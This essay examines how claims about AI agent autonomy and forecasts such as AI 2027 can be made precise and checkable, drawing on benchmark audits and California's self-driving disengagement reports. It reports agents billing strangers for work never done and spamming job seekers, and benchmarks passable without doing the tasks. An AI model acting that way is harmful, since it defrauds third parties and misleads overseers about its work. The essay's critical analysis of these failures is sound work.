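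Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when their odds are vague. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world politics, and rounded them as if the volunteers could choose from only a few phrases. With two phrases, such as "likely" and "unlikely", every forecast above 50% becomes 75% and every forecast below 50% becomes 25%.

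To compare the results, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 60% chance, the score is 0.16 if it happens (0.4²) and 0.36 if it doesn't (0.6²), so lower is better. Rounding increased the average score by these amounts:

| Forecasters | Two grades | Three grades | Seven equal grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 12% | 2% |
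| Untrained people working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% |

With two grades, the median increase in superforecasters' error scores was 142%. Their figures are so high partly because their original scores were very low, so a small extra error is a large percentage. But the best forecasters clearly lose the most from coarse scales. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about "false precision" can be real, but that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. For most people, seven grades lose very little, so words can work well if everyone knows which percentages they stand for.

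This evidence only partly applies to AI 2027. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, while the scenario describes events years ahead. The questions also had to be precise enough for someone to judge the answers afterwards. Friedman and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy is lost when the odds are vague, whereas the sentence about employees is vague about the event itself.

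An exact probability doesn't fix a vague claim. If someone gives an 80% chance that AIs will function like employees by December, nobody will be able to score the forecast in January. A forecast needs both a numerical probability and a specific event, which *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) proposes as the remedy for "vague verbiage".

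Numbers can also make a weak forecast look better than it is. A computational physicist examined one of the models behind AI 2027's dates. In one version, the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite by then wherever it starts. When someone changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

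The authors accepted some of the physicist's criticisms and revised their model. The dates were precise enough to score, which makes errors easier to find, but precision doesn't make a forecast correct. These dates depended far less on what agents could currently do than a reader would have assumed.

### Names that assume what needs to be shown

AI researchers have their own version of this problem. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) found it in the names they gave to parts of their programs. His best-known example, quoted by Melanie Mitchell and repeated in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". That researcher has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether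 anyone still believes that it understands something.

The essay *Truly Part of You* describes a hypothetical program that records the statement "happiness is a state of mind", which looks like knowledge about happiness. Replacing "state of mind" with "G1073" would not change how the program works, but the statement would no longer look like knowledge.

The same substitution works on forecasts. A reader learns nothing from "In 2025, AIs function more like G0034s." But the next sentence in AI 2027 loses little meaning, because it describes what coding agents do, such as taking instructions through Slack. A claim that an agent works "autonomously" becomes uninformative under the substitution unless it also describes what the agent does without help.

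OpenAI's term "research intern" is less vague because the company defined it. If OpenAI had announced a "G0034" instead, readers could still learn from the definition what kind of research tasks the system does and that people direct it. They would lose only what the word "intern" implies beyond the definition, such as learning on the job.

McDermott's test is slightly unfair to forecasters, because they have to describe something nobody has built, while a programmer can describe what an existing loop does. A familiar name may be the best available starting point for a forecast, but it becomes misleading when the forecaster treats it as the whole prediction.

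### The case for the comparison

A forecast full of labels like G0034 would be accurate, but almost nobody would read it. Most business owners and politicians don't know what "85% on SWE-bench Verified" means, but they can immediately picture "like an employee". Kent reluctantly accepted a similar argument. He called colleagues who preferred suggestive phrases to fixed odds "poets", and admitted that his readers probably included just as many poets, who would miss the meaning of a carefully graded estimate.

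The comparison also prompts good questions that a benchmark score does not. An owner who thinks of an agent as a new employee will probably ask what it may spend, who checks its work and what happens if it makes a mistake.

AI 2027 drew almost a million visitors to its website within weeks, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, indicated in an interview that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The critic saw this as proof that the scenario had conveyed the wrong message, a race with China instead of the danger of AI. Another reader thought it was a great success that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause. A vivid story can reach far more people than a table of scores, but writers have less control over what readers learn from it.

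People also bring their own assumptions to a comparison. Someone who hears "employee" may expect the agent to remember last month's instructions and to say when it doesn't understand something. The agent Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, which few owners would expect of a manager.

A comparison can prevent such mistakes if it includes the weakness. AI 2027 later describes a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". The critic complained that this contradicted the earlier sentence about employees, described the tools of April 2025 instead of those of 2026, and left out how badly coding assistants fail at some tasks that aren't especially long. But the critic still called the description quite accurate and credited it with noting that agents need close supervision. Even a hostile reader could accept a comparison with an employee if it mentioned the supervision.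 The case for analogy is therefore good, but it doesn't justify "more like employees", because a few more words would have made that sentence much harder to misread and kept it just as vivid.

### How the objection has aged

Most of the critic's premises were justified in August 2025. METR originally estimated that GPT-5, released that month, would fail half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. AI 2027 itself described agents as unreliable. Nobody could yet point to long, useful runs without close supervision, so it was fair to call autonomy an open question.

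The critic went too far in calling the comparison with employees "pure speculation", and in arguing that one can only know how hard an improvement is after making it. METR had already published six years of data on how quickly time horizons were growing. Extending that trend was risky but better than a blind guess. The last step of the argument was also too strong at the time, because agents that fall short of an employee in one year may need only another year or two.

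Later results partly answer the open question. OpenAI estimates that agents now finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with only light supervision. The claim that agents resemble employees only on the simplest tasks would now be wrong about work of this kind.

The complaint about supervision has held up better. When Epoch AI gave agents its own staff's tasks, it would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and OpenAI's researchers still need to supervise their agents closely. The critic's principle still counts against the comparison when the work is a whole job rather than a task that a machine can check.

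Progress in 2026 doesn't make a claim about 2025 true or the critic's doubts that year unreasonable. But it does suggest that autonomy is arriving late and unevenly, and in that case a missed date does the least damage to the predictions that follow. The main prediction, that AI will take over AI research, is still undecided.

The doubt about faster research has held up least well. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The estimate covers one company and a later period than the scenario's early 2026, so it doesn't prove that the 50% was right. But the scenario defined the 50%, so we can at least compare the two figures, which we couldn't do with a phrase as vague as "more like employees".

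## How to state a claim of autonomy so that it can be checked

Kokotajlo and his co-authors made their forecast of a 50% speedup checkable with only a few lines of definition. A claim that an agent works autonomously needs more definition because it combines several facts that can vary separately. In a January 2026 post that got over six million views (Goldman, 2026), Michael Truell, who runs the coding company Cursor, wrote that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser that "kind of works" while running for a week without any human intervention. His description covers the running time and human help, and is fairly candid about the result, but it omits how long programmers would have needed, how many earlier runs had failed and how anyone tested the browser.

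In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor's own account of its browser project, Lin writes that the agents made "the vast majority of the commits" (saved changes), so they didn't make all of them. Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser and expected the code to have imperfections.

### What the claim has to contain

A checkable claim can still be a short paragraph, but it has to cover eight items:

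| Item | How leaving it out can mislead |
|---|---|
| Date, model and scaffold | Readers may credit today's product with another model's result, or a model with what it can do only inside an elaborate scaffold. |
| Kind of task and human time | Two days of running time may sound like two days of work, and skill at coding may sound like skill at any office job. |
| Success rate and number of attempts | The company may be describing its one success in twenty attempts. |
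| Interventions allowed and counted | A person may have supplied the hardest part of the job in a single hint. |
| Permissions | An agent may look safe only because nobody has yet given it access to anything important. |
| Who verified the result, and how | The agent's own closing message may be the only evidence of success. |
| Cost | Ten parallel attempts may raise the success rate but cost more than paying a person. |
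| Severity of failures | A 5% failure rate could mean a few spelling mistakes or a few leaks of customers' data. |

The description of the tasks can be short. To test coding agents, METR (2025) took 18 issues from two named open-source projects and reported that the maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, averaging 1.3 hours. Readers can see that these times come from people who knew the code, who can be many times faster than newcomers. METR also said it chose only issues with existing tests and started with the shortest, so readers know not to apply the results to the projects' hardest problems.

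Cost and severity are easy to forget, but they can reverse the verdict on an agent. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had cost nearly $3,200, mostly in fees for using the models. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Saying that they "ran a business for three days" would therefore greatly exaggerate what they did.

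The agents' zero success rate doesn't convey the harm either. One agent billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The agent that slept also had a success rate of zero, but a shop owner would much prefer it to these two. The company ran this test itself, with one agent per model, so it can't establish how often such failures happen, but it shows why a claim should describe the worst failures as well as count them.

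### What existing proposals would add

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would mainly add independent verification. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. The body would test the agent privately and issue a certificate if the results supported the case. The certificate would apply only to that model with those prompts and tools in that environment. If the shop gave its agent a new tool for editing the customer database, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

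The certificate would also cover the model, the scaffold and the permissions. However, it sets a maximum level of autonomy and does not measure quality, so a useless agent could be certified at Level 2. The outside body would also have to work quickly, since companies change their models and scaffolds every few months.

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation that measures the least help an agent needs to reach a set success rate. This would add the success rate and the interventions to the claim. The helper, a person or another AI agent, logs the help given in each round. The evaluation can take a lot of work, since placing an agent at Level 1 takes five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the developer expects, then moving up or down.

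The test also needs many tasks. Suppose the shop requires 80% success on 20 repairs, and an agent succeeds 70% of the time however much help it gets. It has a 24% chance of passing any one round by luck and, if the rounds are independent, a 74% chance of passing at least one of the five. Someone reading the log would then attribute a lucky result to the help. With 200 repairs per round, the agent would almost never pass by luck, but few companies would pay for five rounds of 200 long tasks.

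Reporting capability and permission separately takes much less work. Zheng and colleagues can describe their drilling-data agent as "C4/A3", which is short enough for a product label. If the company became more cautious, it could move the agent to A2 without assessing its capability again. They also say the whole system must be rated instead of its parts. Each helper agent is only C3 by itself, but together they find a gap, diagnose the cause and repair it. The label would still need to be accompanied by a success rate and a task length.

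The eight-axis profile by Porter and colleagues would add the agent's surroundings to the claim, with two axes covering how varied they are and how quickly they change. An agent could repair either a frozen copy of the checkout program or the live shop during a sale without intervention, but only in the live shop would it have to cope with prices that change while it works. Users choose the levels themselves from written descriptions, based on how they intend to deploy the system. A profile is therefore a good way to state the conditions of a claim, but it isn't evidence that the agent performs well under them.

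None of these proposals helps if the test behind the success rate is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding such faults. It covers task validity (whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested), outcome validity (whether a passing score means that the agent succeeded), and reporting (whether the report explains the test's limits). Of ten popular tests assessed in the paper, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all had gaps in reporting.

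Some of the flaws were serious. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The empty responses earned points because some requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, were impossible, and the test counted an empty response as a correct refusal. On SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

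Developers can use the checklist on their own work too. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new test in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. One agent does the research, another scores it on data the first can't see, and a third looks for cheating. The paper reports how much results vary between runs. It also names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap, which is far better than guessing at the missing figures. Readers can learn how well the agents did, but not how long a researcher would have needed.

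The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that Lassiter and Bent describe, is strongest on cost and scaffold. It runs agents on nine tests with the same software, compares them on several measures instead of accuracy alone, and searches their logs for shortcuts. Severity gets the least attention in these proposals. In Zheng and colleagues' proposal, reviewers consider possible harm when they set permissions, but a buyer would also want to know what harm the agent has already done.

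### What California learned from counting takeovers

California has tried to measure autonomy by counting interventions. Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report each year how far the cars had driven themselves and how often they disengaged. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) counted a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardized measure of the technology.

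California's disengagement reports weren't very standardized in practice, because each company decided for itself when safety had required a takeover. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses "disengagement" for every time the automated mode turns off, and notes that California's definition is narrower. According to The Robot Report, Cruise announced one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, a figure that depends heavily on which disengagements counted as reportable. The blog post *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* concludes that differing definitions had made the numbers almost meaningless.

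Even the DMV's descriptions of the rule vary. The definition quoted in CleanTechnica's *Annual Autonomous Car Disengagement Report Shows Waymo & GM Leading The Pack* (2018) covers only failures and takeovers needed for safety. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the state's new 2026 rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

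The lowest rate any company reported fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. The cars had probably improved, but driving on easier roads or counting fewer kinds of disengagement would also have lowered the rate. A company could also lower its rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. Companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars in commercial service, so the figures left out the cars they trusted most. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but journalists had been using them to rank companies for years.

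The DMV has now dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Test drivers' takeovers now count only if they follow a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. Companies still judge what a malfunction is. Commenters on the draft had asked for the change partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers.

The new rule on hard braking leaves much less to judgement, because nobody has to decide whether the braking was necessary. As proposed that February, it covers any braking in testing that slows a car by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

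A company that reports interventions in an agent's work could log every message, approval and correction, then sort them by a published rule. "The developer changed at least one line of the agent's code" is easier to apply consistently than "the developer made a significant correction". The company should also report how closely anyone was watching. Unlike a self-driving car whose test driver watches the road all the time, an agent may have no interventions because nobody looked at its work.

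For its paper, Waymo simulated what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over, then counted the cases that would have ended in a collision. The shop could do something similar when the developer interrupts a repair. The scaffold would save the state of the work, and a copy of the agent would continue in an isolated copy of the shop. The interruption was unnecessary if the copied agent found its own mistake, and necessary if it reported success with the double discount still there. Ideally, an outsider should run this test, because a company that designs its own simulation can make its interventions look unnecessary.

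### Three claims rewritten

AI 2027's sentence "AIs function more like employees" becomes much longer when it includes the scenario's explanations, its footnote and a co-author's later statement about the date:

> By the end of August 2025, coding agents will take instructions through workplace chat and make substantial changes to code on their own, sometimes saving hours or days, but they will be unreliable in practice. The best will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast does not specify the model or scaffold, the share of real changes that agents will get right, the number of attempts, the cost, how much supervision agents will need, what permissions they will have, who will check their changes, or how severe their failures will be.

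The phrase "sometimes saving hours or days" would be true even if an agent had saved that much time only twice. The most useful addition would have been a measure of supervision, such as how many corrections an agent would need in a day's work, because the scenario's critic and its defenders disagreed about how much supervision agents would need.

For ter Haar's claim that agents at Monks worked for 36 to 48 hours without mistakes, Digiday supports this version:

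Some coding agents at the agency Monks ran for 36 to 48 hours, mostly on the agency's own software, using requirements that staff had written beforehand. On projects lasting several days, agents tested their code against the requirements and reviewed each other's work. An executive says the agents made no mistakes. It is unknown which models were used, when the runs took place, how long the tasks would take a person, how many runs there were and what share failed. It is also unknown whether anyone intervened during the runs, what permissions the agents had, how much the runs cost, what faults were found later and whether anyone independent checked the code.

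"Not making mistakes" is also ambiguous. Coding agents normally write code, see a test fail and fix the code, so ter Haar probably meant that the finished code passed its tests. Monks may soon have to keep better records, because some of its clients want a single registry where they can switch agents off, track what each one spends and rate its work. That registry would show the cost and an outside opinion on quality, two of the items missing from the claim.

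"The model has a time horizon of 16 hours" needs the fewest additions, since METR publishes most of the details:

> METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 on self-contained software tasks, using a scaffold METR chose, with six attempts per task and no human help. Success meant passing tests with fixed criteria. METR estimates that the model would succeed at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled person, new to the project, 16 hours. For 80% success, the length falls to about three hours. The true length for 50% success may be much longer, but the suite has too few long tasks to tell. The estimate does not cover the cost of the runs, the severity of the failures, or what the model would do with wider permissions.

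The short version leaves out "at least", so it understates what the model may be able to do on these tasks. It also leaves out the 50% and the kind of task, so readers who don't know them will probably overestimate what the model can do at work.

### The price of a complete claim

Long tasks are expensive to repeat. A company needs about 96 independent tasks to estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. One of the agents that attempted an unpublished research question had a budget of $3,000. At that price, 96 runs would cost $288,000, not including the cost of paying people to do the same tasks or grade the results.

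A small company can't be expected to spend this much, but it can report how few runs it did. "One success in three attempts" is an honest claim, and a statistician can calculate that it is consistent with true success rates from about 1% to 91%. "Our agent completed a two-day project" could describe the same three attempts, but it suggests that the agent usually succeeds.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some data private, since logs of an agent's work may contain customers' details, unreleased products or security flaws. They should therefore let an outside body inspect the logs in confidence, as Feng and colleagues' certificates would require and as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's research. These privacy concerns don't justify withholding the number of attempts. A business customer can also demand the records in its contract, which may work sooner than waiting for a law.

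Even a complete claim can be gamed. A company could choose the tasks after seeing which ones its agent completed, or put so much help into the instructions that the agent has little left to decide. It could also replace the person who approves each step with a second AI agent and truthfully report no human intervention. Feng and colleagues count another AI as a user, so they would rate the first agent as much less autonomous than a definition that counts only human intervention would.

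The best protection against cheating is to publish the tasks and counting rules before the runs start, or to let an outsider choose the tasks. This doesn't remove the incentive, but it makes some kinds of cheating much harder.

### A strict definition or a graded one

Under a strict definition, an agent does a task autonomously only if nobody intervenes and someone independent verifies the result. Under a graded definition, evaluators report how well the agent does with different amounts of help. Suppose the shop's agent completes 40% of eight-hour repairs alone, 70% if someone approves its actions, and 90% if it also gets one hint. Evaluators would report only the 40% under the strict definition and all three figures under the graded one.

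The graded definition is better for a safety threshold, because a strict one would miss a dangerous agent that needs only a click of approval. A company could also keep such an agent below a strict threshold by adding an approval step. The threshold should depend on what the agent can do with as much help as a malicious user could easily provide. This will sometimes impose safeguards on an agent that didn't need them, but that is usually less harmful than missing a dangerous one. The independent check from the strict definition is still worth keeping, because a company has an incentive to find that its own model falls below the threshold.

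A product claim should use the strict definition. A shop owner who buys an "autonomous" agent may plan to leave it alone overnight, so she needs to know the 40% figure. Advertising the 90% as autonomy would mislead her, even if every repair in the test was real. The seller can still publish the other two figures, which may matter more to an owner who plans to supervise the agent.

Forecasts work best with a series of graded milestones, each with a strict test. If a forecast has only one milestone, such as an agent that can do a programmer's whole job without help, readers can't judge it until the milestone is reached or its deadline passes. If the deadline is missed, they can't tell whether the milestone is slightly delayed or out of reach. Greenblatt's dated steps towards powerful AI avoid this problem, although "most engineering tasks" would be easier to judge if Greenblatt gave a percentage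 and named the set of tasks.

For the shop's kind of work, a forecaster might write that by the end of 2027, some publicly available agent will complete 80% of a published set of eight-hour repairs without intervention, and 95% with at most one hint, as judged by the programs' maintainers. These numbers are only illustrative. If the agents reached 95% with a hint but only 50% alone, everyone could see that the forecaster had judged their skill correctly but overestimated their independence.
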